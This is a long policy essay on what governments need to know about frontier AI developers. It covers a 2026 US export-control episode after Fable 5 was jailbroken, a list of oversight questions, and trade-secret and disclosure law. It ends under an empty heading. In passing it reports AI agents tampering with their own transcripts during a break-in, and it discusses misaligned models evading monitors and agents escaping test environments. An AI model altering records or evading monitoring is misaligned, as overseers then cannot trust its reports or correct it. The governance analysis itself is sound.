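The order followed a tip from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. The Decoder adds that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then called a meeting of senior White House officials.

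The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. These accounts are compatible, since a company may well refuse a request that nobody will explain.

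Officials knew that Amazon's researchers had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. They were also worried about who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked, and the firm named in press reports denied any link with China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

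Officials therefore had two worries, that members of the public could get past Fable 5's safeguards and that Mythos 5 might reach a hostile state through a partner. Amazon's report was evidence only about the safeguards, but the law Lutnick used was largely about hostile states. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. But it calls a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented, and notes that Commerce had previously held that using cloud software remotely was not an export. One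 Anthropic customer has sued to overturn the order.

Before signing, Lutnick needed to know whether the jailbreak let people do anything new. Testers could have checked this quickly by giving the same tasks to other models. On the evening of the order, Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. By 30 June, Anthropic had reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but government testers could have repeated the comparison. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked only what defenders normally ask.

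Even with that comparison, an official might reasonably worry that someone who had found a small gap in the safeguards would soon find a larger one, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. The official would then need to know how much skill and time an attacker needs to get from this jailbreak to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but it expects that people will eventually find one.

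Lutnick also needed to know whether Anthropic could shut out foreigners without shutting out everyone. It could not, and someone could have found that out with a phone call. The published accounts do not show whether anyone at Commerce asked. The answer mattered because the order also cut off American organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their own software. Officials may have wanted a complete shutdown, but a decision-maker who wanted only to keep the models from foreign intelligence services should have known that the order would do much more.

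Another question was what foreign states could obtain elsewhere. Later that month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that, according to officials, Chinese and Japanese developers had gained on Mythos faster than intelligence agencies had expected. If a foreign model were going to match Mythos 5 within three months, an export control could delay foreign states' access to that capability by three months at most, and officials would have to decide whether the delay was worth the damage to an American company.

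Nobody seems to have decided in advance what would end the restriction. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick gave no reason for it in the letter, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Officials reportedly first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing his department's evaluation of the models' current diversion risks. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols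 for future models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. If officials had written down such terms on 12 June, Anthropic could have started working to meet them at once.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged Commerce to publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses. Those would have been good questions for officials to answer privately as well. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. These scores would have helped on 12 June. But Anthropic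 is drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and low scores would suit companies that sell models, so a government should use its own testers to score jailbreaks.

The order may still have been right. Officials may have had intelligence they did not disclose, and a company can restore a suspended service more easily than a hospital can recover from a cyberattack. That argument supports a pause of a few days while testers compare the models, but the restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Mythos had been in limited use since April, so the government had two months to prepare its questions.

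### Four other decisions

Before asking a developer to delay a release, officials can compare the new model with those already on sale, as in the water-plant example. Sobhan reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Whether to delay a training run is harder to judge because there is no finished model to test. Officials can estimate the model's abilities from the planned computing power and the developer's earlier models, but the estimate may be badly wrong. Training can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, which leaves time to test partly trained versions. It may therefore be more useful for officials to ask, a month before the run begins, when the developer will test for dangerous abilities and what result would make it stop. If the developer cannot name such a result, the minister has a specific reason to ask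 for a delay.

The decision to order stronger security depends on whether a capable thief could copy the model's weights before the developer noticed. Officials need the answer before training ends, because a theft cannot be reversed. Barnett argues that even a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to other states. The developer's own assurance is weak evidence that the weights are secure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. A sensible rule for closing the question would therefore require an outside team to attempt the theft. Officials should also ask which improvement would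 slow a thief most and how long it would take to install, because an order to "improve security" gives the developer little to act on.

An incident requires several decisions at different speeds. Within hours, officials must decide whether to warn victims or ask a company to shut systems down, so they need to know whether the incident is still going on. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts during the Hugging Face break-in, so investigators also need to know whether the agents involved could have altered the records. Within days, officials must decide whether to warn other developers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later disclosed similar but less involved incidents, so the same weakness may exist in several places. The decision whether to change the law comes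 in the following months and depends on what caused the incident and whether existing rules could have prevented it.

Negotiating limits with another state requires information about both sides. Barnett considers an agreement that bans training above a set amount of computing power and moves all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. A negotiator would want to know the largest training run the other state could complete on undeclared chips. She would also have to ask her own defence ministry whether it would let foreign inspectors into military data centres, because the other side will probably ask for the same access she wants.

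She would also need to know how long a threshold would remain useful. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by threefold to sixtyfold a year according to estimates Barnett cites. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If training time and chip quality stay the same, two years of threefold improvement would cut the number to about 11,000, and two years of sixtyfold improvement to fewer than 30. Inspectors who monitored every cluster of more than 10,000 chips would catch the run that used 11,000 but miss the one that used fewer than 30. Because the estimates differ so much, she should probably insist on a date for revising the threshold.

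Barnett also rates how easily governments could recover from setbacks, which helps in setting deadlines. He considers a state's refusal to allow inspections reversible, the spread of chips to untracked places difficult to reverse, and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. These are one researcher's judgements, but the reasoning is sound. Officials who learn of a refusal too late can keep negotiating, but they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

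### A list of questions

The table below collects questions from all five decisions. It covers one developer and, where relevant, one foreign state. Officials would add the developer's name, exact dates and closing rules.

| Head | Question | Decision | When officials need the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | With its safeguards bypassed, can the new model complete attacks that no available model can complete? | Delay; export controls | Before release |
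| Capabilities | How many months behind is the best foreign model on the same tests? | Export controls; limits | Every quarter |
| AI research automation | What share of the developer's research do AI systems complete without a person checking the result? | Delay; limits | Every quarter |
| AI research automation | Is the developer finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power faster than a year ago? | Delay; limits | Every quarter |
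| Computing power | How much computing power will the next large training run use, where, and from what date? | Delay; security | Two months before the run |
| Computing power | What is the largest training run the other state could complete on undeclared chips within a year? | Limits | Before negotiators agree a threshold |
| Internal deployment | Do staff use a model stronger than any on sale, and which company systems can it change without human approval? | Security; delay | Within two weeks of first use |
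| Security | Could a foreign intelligence service copy the weights before the developer noticed? | Security | Before training ends |
| Security | Which outside organisations can use restricted models, and do any have ties to foreign military intelligence? | Export controls | Before they get access |
| Incidents | Is the incident over, and could the AI systems involved have altered the records? | Incident response | Within hours |
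| Incidents | Do other developers have the same weakness? | Incident response | Within a week |
| Plans and internal controls | Which models does the developer plan to train or release in the next six months? | All five | Every quarter |
| Plans and internal controls | Who can stop a training run or release, and what test result would make them do it? | Delay | A month before the run or release |
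| Plans and internal controls | Can the developer cut off one group of users without shutting down the model for everyone? | Export controls; incident response | Before release |

These 14 questions would make a short list for one developer, but putting 12 of them to six companies would already produce 72, a few more than Colby's list for 1975. Officials do not need to ask every developer every question. A company that keeps no stronger model for internal use only needs to confirm that every quarter, and a company that releases its weights does not have to protect them from theft. Some questions also go to people outside the companies. A developer can describe its own plans, but intelligence agencies or government testers have to find out how far behind foreign models are.

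The headings help officials spot gaps, but a single fact can matter under several of them. For example, if a developer moves half its computing power from serving customers to running AI systems that do research, the change is evidence about research automation, internal deployment and the company's plans. Officials should record it once and link it to each question it affects, so that they don't ask the company for the same figure three times.

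### What published proposals ask for

Several groups published their own lists in 2026, mostly of things developers should disclose. In April Charnock and colleagues drew up questions about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of internally deployed models. In August the Institute for Progress proposed five categories: general capabilities and the science of AI; AI's ability to do AI research; how companies are automating their own research; how they manage the resulting risks and incidents; and the documents that set out how a model should behave. In September Chan and colleagues grouped reportable information by whether it would help to judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, detect the start of one, or assess human oversight. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration in which AI systems compress years of AI progress into months or less.

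These three proposals agree most closely about AI research automation. All three call for information on which research tasks companies give to AI systems, how closely people supervise the work, and how companies divide their computing power. They also recommend giving some of this information to governments or trusted outside parties when publishing it would reveal too much to competitors. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because Charnock and colleagues build partly on earlier work by Chan.

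Chan and colleagues make the clearest connection between a statistic and a decision. They ask how companies divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI systems do all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows because additional research labour doesn't make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the pace would increase tenfold in about 18 months. The estimates rest on limited data, but a government that trusted them would prepare emergency powers now. It could take longer to prepare them if it expected *r* to be below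 1.

Their list of reportable information includes little about theft of model weights or a model's usefulness to criminals and terrorists, because they want to know whether AI research is about to accelerate. But a model could help someone make a biological weapon even if research did not speed up.

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on models already doing important work inside a company, including those that customers can also buy. This is a sensible choice, because a definition limited to models kept exclusively for internal use would drop a model from the reports on the day it went on sale, even if researchers continued to use it in the same way. But their table covers only the proportion of internal computing that goes to these models, not how much computing power the company has. It also omits planned training runs and any record of incidents, though it covers whether staff have channels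 for reporting them.

The Institute for Progress covers more technical detail than the others, including what data companies train on and how much each training method contributes to progress. Its five categories omit the security of weights and the total stock of chips, although it recommends separate government action on both. One reason is that it generally prefers public disclosure, and a company cannot safely publish its security weaknesses. The institute also opposes legally requiring companies to disclose the scientific and automation metrics, and would limit mandates to risk management, incidents and model behaviour documents. A government that followed this advice might have no power to obtain information that the institute itself considers useful.

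Barnett's August paper, *The Closing Window*, covers what governments would have to track to enforce an agreement limiting AI development, including where chips are made and kept, the size of training runs, and research that could make a limit on computing power ineffective. Companies' internal procedures matter less to such an agreement, because inspectors would check chips and data centres rather than rely on developers' reports. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit governments that rely on legal liability or company reporting. His approach is therefore more useful to negotiators than to officials who must assess a new model within days.

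Lutnick could not have learned from any of the three disclosure lists which outside organisations could use Mythos 5, or whether Anthropic could block only foreign users. The lists mainly cover what developers do inside their own organisations, whereas he was deciding who outside could have the product. They consist largely of topics and measurements, without a named decision-maker or a rule for closing each item. Charnock and colleagues come closest to a timetable, suggesting that developers report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A government can borrow many of these items, but it still has to decide what it would do with each answer.

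### Dangers that nobody has listed

One objection to this method is that nobody can list unknown dangers in advance. Before July 2026, an official might have asked whether an AI agent could escape from a test environment, but asking about a coordinated attack like the one on Hugging Face would have taken unusual foresight. Starting from decisions could make the problem worse, because officials tend to list decisions they have faced before.

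One reply is to include some open-ended questions. For example, officials could ask a developer every quarter what its models had done that surprised its own researchers. They can close the question once they have read the answer and either followed it up or recorded that they found nothing to pursue, then reopen it the next quarter. The Institute for Progress similarly wants companies' disclosures to include researchers' qualitative impressions. The company's lawyers will probably review a written answer, though, so it may contain very little.

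Observers placed inside the company may learn more. The institute wants CAISI to place staff with frontier developers, where they could observe major research projects and attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider embedding independent auditors, and compare the idea to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Someone who attends meetings every week can notice a problem that questionnaires don't cover. That person may also come to share the company's outlook, so governments should rotate the staff they place there. Whistleblower protections let employees report a danger that neither the company nor the inspector has acted on.

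Another reply is to exempt some collection from the list. A government might let testers spend a tenth of their time on whatever they consider strange or neglected. A tenth is a guess, and officials could adjust it after counting how many useful new questions the work produced in a year. Without some discipline, testers will spend this time on whatever they already enjoy studying. One rule would be to drop any finding that has not led to a question tied to a decision within 90 days.

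Even if collection were free, a government would still need a list of questions. No government requirement prompted Amazon's discovery, and the White House learned of it during a call about another subject. The warning came in time for the administration to act, but the administration could have judged it better if it had already agreed how to compare a jailbroken model with the models on sale.

Free collection is also risky when the target is a domestic company, because officials who do not have to explain why they want something can end up watching the firm's employees or gathering commercial information that no decision requires. Officials should therefore be free to choose their subjects but not their methods. Testers might examine any odd behaviour in a model they already have permission to test, but would need a written question before asking the company for more data.

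## What a state needs to know and what a company keeps secret

When a government questions a developer, the developer's lawyers will want to know which answers could hurt the company if they leaked. Officials can often reduce that risk by asking for less. For example, to find out whether a model can break into a water company's control systems, testers have to use the model, but they don't have to know how the developer trained it. To narrow a request this way, officials first need to know what the company is protecting and who else wants it.

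### What developers guard

A developer's most valuable secret is usually its model weights. It also guards its training methods, including its code and records of failed experiments, which could save a rival months of repeating them. Its training data may include text it has bought or examples it has generated with its own models. A rival could use the developer's product plans to cut prices just before a launch, or its customer contracts to offer each customer a slightly better deal.

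In a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former employees, Elon Musk's company xAI gave an unusually detailed list of what it considers secret. *XAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* (Tishler, 2025) reports that xAI claimed the source code and architecture of its Grok model, its training processes, its chip allocation, and its methods for cabling and cooling data centres. The list also included product roadmaps, performance figures, suppliers' prices and future research directions. A judge later dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). The dismissal on those grounds does not settle which items were trade secrets, and a company suing a competitor has an incentive to claim as many as it can.

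US federal law treats a company's information as a trade secret only if it passes two tests, set out in section 1839 of title 18 of the US Code. The definition covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information. First, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Second, the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. Proper means include independent discovery and reverse engineering (examining a product to work out how it was made). To win a civil suit, the owner must also show that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly.

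Model weights easily pass both tests if they are unpublished and kept behind strict access controls, but fail both if anyone can download them. The size of a data centre may fail if a competitor can estimate it from satellite images and electricity permits, although what the company does with the chips inside may pass. An accident is harder to classify. A developer whose AI agents broke into a hospital's computers would want to keep that secret, but mainly to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, since a competitor couldn't build anything just from knowing it happened.

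A company has no general right to refuse a lawful government demand for information, even if the information is a genuine trade secret. Under section 1833 of the same title, the federal trade-secret provisions do not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a government body. The section also protects anyone who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That protection does not help an employee who is worried about something dangerous but legal.

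### Key intelligence topics

Companies also gather intelligence about one another, and some of them learned how from the state. McGonagle (2016), in *Competitive Intelligence*, traces the corporate practice to Michael Porter's 1980 book *Competitive Strategy*, which described a system for analysing competitors. He also mentions some evidence that officials retiring from American intelligence agencies brought the idea into business at about the same time. Jan Herring, a former CIA officer, set up one of the first full-time units, at Motorola, and later adapted Colby's Key Intelligence Questions into what he called key intelligence topics.

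Herring explained the method in a 1999 article, *Key Intelligence Topics*. Analysts interview a company's senior managers and sort what they need to know under three headings: decisions they are about to make, developments they want early warning of, and important players such as competitors, customers and regulators. Like the method in the previous section, it starts from the decisions a particular person has to make.

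But a state and a competitor have different aims. Suppose a competitor's head of sales and a government official both want to know when a developer will release its next model. The head of sales wants to cut her prices a week before the release, which works best if the developer doesn't know she has the date. The official wants to have testers ready, so he can ask the developer directly. He may later have to defend his decision in court or before the legislature. He should also put the same question to every developer in the same position, including those the government likes, while the head of sales can concentrate on the one rival that threatens her sales.

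An official must also keep one company's answers from helping another. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 barred American agencies from intercepting communications to obtain foreign companies' trade secrets for the commercial benefit of American firms. A domestic overseer needs a similar rule, because developers will say very little to an agency that might pass their plans to a competitor.

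### Levels and recipes

An overseeing state mostly needs to know how capable a model is, how fast models are improving and what has gone wrong, while a state or company that wants to copy the model needs to know how to make it. If this is true, a developer can answer most of an overseer's questions without revealing much that would help others copy the model.

The 14 questions in the previous section support the claim fairly well, since none of them is about how a developer trains its models. Cases of alleged theft also support it. In March 2024, the Justice Department announced an indictment accusing a Google engineer of copying trade secrets to his personal account while secretly affiliating himself with Chinese AI companies. The files allegedly described the chips and software behind Google's AI data centres, information that would be far more useful for building a system than for judging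 how dangerous it was.

But the list also includes questions about a developer's plans, the outside users of its restricted models and who can stop a training run. The answers are not recipes, but a commercial rival without the chips to use a recipe might prefer to have the plans. Test scores can also be sensitive, which is presumably why xAI included performance figures in its claim. The table below therefore counts both rival companies and foreign states as possible copiers.

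| Guarded by the firm | Needed by the overseer | Wanted by a copier | Least revealing form that would still answer the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model can do, and whether a thief could take it | The weights | Tests on the company's own computers; the result of an attempted theft by an outside team |
| Training methods and code | Whether new models are improving faster than earlier ones | The code, settings and records of failed experiments | Scores of successive models on the same tests |
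| Training data | Whether it includes hazardous material, such as laboratory instructions for altering viruses | The data, and how the firm cleaned or generated it | Yes or no for each named category, after an auditor's check |
| Data-centre design | The size, location and start date of the next large training run | Chip layouts, cooling designs and the software that connects the chips | A size range, a region and a month |
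| Division of computing power | Whether more of it is going to research by AI systems | The mixture that produces the best models | An index of growth, with a broad band for the current share |
| Sources of algorithmic gains | Whether a limit on chips would slow progress | Which changes worked | The share due to more computing power, rounded to the nearest tenth |
| Security weaknesses | Whether a capable intruder would succeed, and when the firm will fix the flaw | The flaw | Pass or fail against a specified attacker, with a repair date |
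| Product plans | Which powerful models are coming, and when | Features, prices and launch dates | Private notice of models above an agreed level of capability |
| Customers | Whether users of restricted models have ties to a hostile military | Names, prices and contract terms | A check of users' names against a government list, reporting only the matches |

The forms in the last column are harder to check than a full answer. If a developer reports that it uses between 50,000 and 100,000 chips, an official cannot tell whether it actually uses 200,000. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify reports about a company's internal models. One remedy is to let an inspector see the exact number and report only the range. The company then must trust one inspector with the figure instead of everyone who reads the report.

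### Competitive harm and embarrassment

Charnock and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of each kind of disclosure on their list. Some of the risks are commercial. If a company discloses which public model an internal model is related to, outsiders can infer what safety training the internal model probably had. But the disclosure could also reveal that the company has trained a new base model, well before its release. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

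How a company uses its models is similarly sensitive. If regulators know that an AI system generates training data for its successors, they can ask how an error would spread from one model to the next. A competitor might learn from the same information a new way to use its own systems. Charnock and colleagues would limit public reports to general descriptions, such as help with coding, and give trusted outsiders the details about particular training processes. They cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions.

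Charnock and colleagues also describe other risks that are mainly about reputation. A company may not want to admit that it has weak procedures for dealing with employees' concerns, or that nobody supervises a model for hours at a time. Private reporting would spare it bad publicity, but they concede that a regulator might still find its practices inadequate. Regulators exist partly to find such problems, so officials shouldn't let a company withhold information for that reason. For each item a company wants to keep back, they could ask who could use the information and how. The risk that a competitor could copy its training process would justify secrecy, but the risk of public criticism would not.

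A company that must publish its internal reviews may stop looking hard for problems because it fears embarrassment, which leaves less for the state to find. It may also point to a competitor with weaker rules and argue that its own are good enough. Confidential reviews reduce the first danger because staff can record a problem without publicizing it.

Charnock and colleagues think four disclosures would be useful while posing little burden or risk to companies: which worrying behaviours a developer watches for and how it would respond to them, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. A company could disclose all four without revealing a technical recipe if it described its safeguards in general terms. But they chose these four partly because companies could easily accept them,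 so the choice does not show that an overseer can do without information that companies would be less willing to share.

### Facts that both the overseer and the copier want

Whether companies should disclose how they divide their computing power is one of the harder questions. They use some for pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting very large amounts of text, and some for reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as maths problems and software rewards correct answers. They also use it to run experiments, serve customers and run AI systems that do research. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how much computing power goes to each use. Officials could then see whether a company was moving from selling its models to having them do research, but a competitor could learn which division worked without paying for the trials.

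Charnock and colleagues also warn that if one company publicly reported a large shift towards internal research, its competitors might feel they had to speed up their own. They recommend publishing summaries or adjusted figures that hide the original amounts, and giving regulators the exact numbers privately where a summary would not be enough.

Suppose a developer raises the share of its computing power that goes to AI-run research from 20% in January to 36% in June. It could publish an index that rises from 100 to 180, which would show the rapid growth without revealing the actual shares. But a rise from 1% to 1.8% would give the same index and matter much less, so officials also need a broad range for the share, such as "between a quarter and a half". Economists estimating the returns to research effort would need more exact figures. They could do the calculation at the company's offices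 and take away only the estimate.

The sources of algorithmic gains present a similar problem. A developer's models may improve because of more chips, better data, better training methods or distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. The Institute for Progress wants companies to break down their progress by cause in units of "effective compute", which express an improvement as the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain. This would help officials predict the effect of limiting chips, which would slow progress considerably if most of it comes from more chips, but much less if most of it comes from better methods.

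A competitor trying to copy the work would use the same breakdown to decide where to put its researchers. Even a general hint may help. In September 2024 OpenAI announced its o1 model and reported that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer, but it did not publish the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly on several tests. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so it is hard to say how much the announcement helped. Officials deciding about chips need only the rough share of progress that came from more computing power. A detailed breakdown can stay with a few specialists until competitors have made the same discoveries.

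A vague answer about security weaknesses can be nearly useless, so someone outside the company needs the details. Officials who are told only "pass" or "fail" can't judge whether the test was any good or warn another developer with the same flaw. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave American and British government testers unreleased versions of the filters that block harmful requests. The testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

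Publishing such details before companies fix the flaw would help attackers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that it could also help a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, to evade monitoring. They consider it generally safe for companies to describe the methods that shape a model's behaviour. For the particular monitors and filters that catch violations, they recommend encrypted transfers to trusted reviewers and redacted public reports. A flaw becomes less sensitive once every affected company has fixed it, so officials can set a date for reviewing what to release.

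### How much disclosure would hurt

The Institute for Progress thinks fears about disclosure are manageable. It argues that most or all leading American and Chinese developers probably already understand the industry's general technical measures, such as how performance improves with more training, so publishing them probably wouldn't change who is ahead. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies don't know about.

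The argument is plausible for general trends, since researchers change employers and companies study one another's products closely. But it is a judgement about what competitors know, and there is some reason to doubt it, since developers spend money and effort hiding facts that, on this view, their rivals already have. Some of that secrecy may be habit or legal caution. Some may protect exact figures when everyone knows the general pattern, as when every developer knows that reinforcement learning works but not how much of it a competitor uses.

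A government could test the argument privately by asking each American developer to estimate its competitors' figures, then comparing the estimates with what those competitors had reported. If the estimates were close, American rivals would learn little from publication. Intelligence agencies would have to judge separately what Chinese developers know, probably with much less certainty.

For facts about a single company, the Institute for Progress argues instead that the public interest in research automation outweighs commercial sensitivity, even if competitors would learn something. That is a strong reason to give the information to the government, which might have to act on it, but a weaker reason to publish it, because officials can often act on a private report. Publication would also let outside researchers find mistakes that officials have missed.

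Security officials worry more about theft, and an arrest in October 2026 added to their concern. Federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The device was in a USB port behind a television, according to the criminal complaint described in the Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the theft of such technology a serious threat to national security.

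The engineer is charged with intercepting oral communications, not espionage, and has pleaded not guilty. In November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors said in a 23 November filing that they had found dozens of recordings from OpenAI on his computer, many containing discussions of possible trade secrets, and that he had been in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. A judge ordered his release on bond the day after the filing. Prosecutors then asked a court to revoke his release, and Focal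 News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that a hearing was due on 3 December.

If the allegations about the recordings are true, a listener could have learned a good deal about OpenAI's plans without access to its model weights. That would be a reason to protect product plans and partnerships more carefully than a simple division between test scores and training recipes suggests. It would be little evidence of harm from publishing a few agreed measures, because a company can choose what to report, unlike what a hidden microphone records.

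### The government's own file

CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' claim that OpenAI executives met government officials in the conference room around the time someone installed the device there. An agency's conversations with a developer may therefore be worth stealing even if the agency keeps no documents.

An agency that does keep documents may be a better target for thieves than any single company, because a government file on six developers would also show which was ahead, which had the weakest security and what the government was worried about. Governments have a poor record of protecting files like this. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen records from background checks on about 21.5 million people. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China got into the email of Gina Raimondo, then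 Commerce Secretary, whose department now houses CAISI.

The simplest way for an agency to protect a company's sensitive information is not to keep it. Inspectors can read the most sensitive material at the company and write down only their conclusion. For example, an official deciding whether to order stronger security may need to know that an outside team copied a model's weights in four days, but the team's instructions for doing so can stay with the developer. When an agency needs details, it can keep each company's records separately, limit who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

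If the agency deletes its evidence and the developer later changes its own records, nobody can show whether the original judgement was sound. As a compromise, the company could keep the documents while the agency keeps a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different code, so investigators could detect tampering without the agency storing the secret. The law would still need to require the company to preserve the files.

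### Legal protection after a company has answered

In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it under an assurance of privacy. The Court rejected lower courts' decades-old test, which often required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The ruling makes it easier for developers to keep the answers they give agencies from the public, including some whose release would cause more embarrassment than commercial harm.

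Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold a record but doesn't by itself require it to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, with penalties that include up to a year in prison and dismissal. But another law or a valid regulation can authorise disclosure. The freedom-of-information exemptions also don't entitle agencies to withhold records from Congress, so a developer that trusts an agency may still worry that a congressional committee will request the same file.

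In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets protected by state law are property under the Constitution, so the government may have to pay if it takes them by using or disclosing them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides. The company objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when considering other companies' applications.

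Whether the agency had to pay Monsanto depended on the rules in force when the company submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark information as a trade secret and barred the agency from revealing it. If the agency revealed data that Monsanto had submitted and marked in those years, it could owe the company compensation. After Congress changed the rules in 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could use and disclose its data on certain terms, but still submitted it in return for permission to sell its products. The court held that using or disclosing the data on those terms was not a taking.

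The decision gives governments considerable freedom to require information as a condition of selling a dangerous product, though later cases have narrowed it. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a programme that took part of farmers' raisin crops, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit like permission to sell pesticides. If Congress required developers to reveal secrets before releasing a model, a court might have to decide whether permission to release it was a special benefit. A model that can attack power stations seems closer to a pesticide than to raisins. The comparison is less obvious for a model that a company uses only internally, because the government would not be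 giving the company permission to sell anything.

The 1978 pesticide rules let the public see the results of safety tests but generally kept manufacturing processes secret. The EPA could still disclose a process when necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk of injury. A law on AI developers could make a similar division between test results and training methods, with an exception for emergencies. Because *Monsanto* depended so much on what the company knew when it handed over its data, officials should put the disclosure terms in writing before a developer sends them anything.

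## Turning a question into indicators that can be measured

Even an honest developer may not know the answers to some of the government's questions. No company has a record of how much AI speeds up its research, for example, because it can't rerun the past year without AI. Officials have to infer such answers from indicators. They should choose the indicators before seeing any readings, because once people have seen a result, they can make almost anything fit what they already believe.

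### What makes an indicator useful

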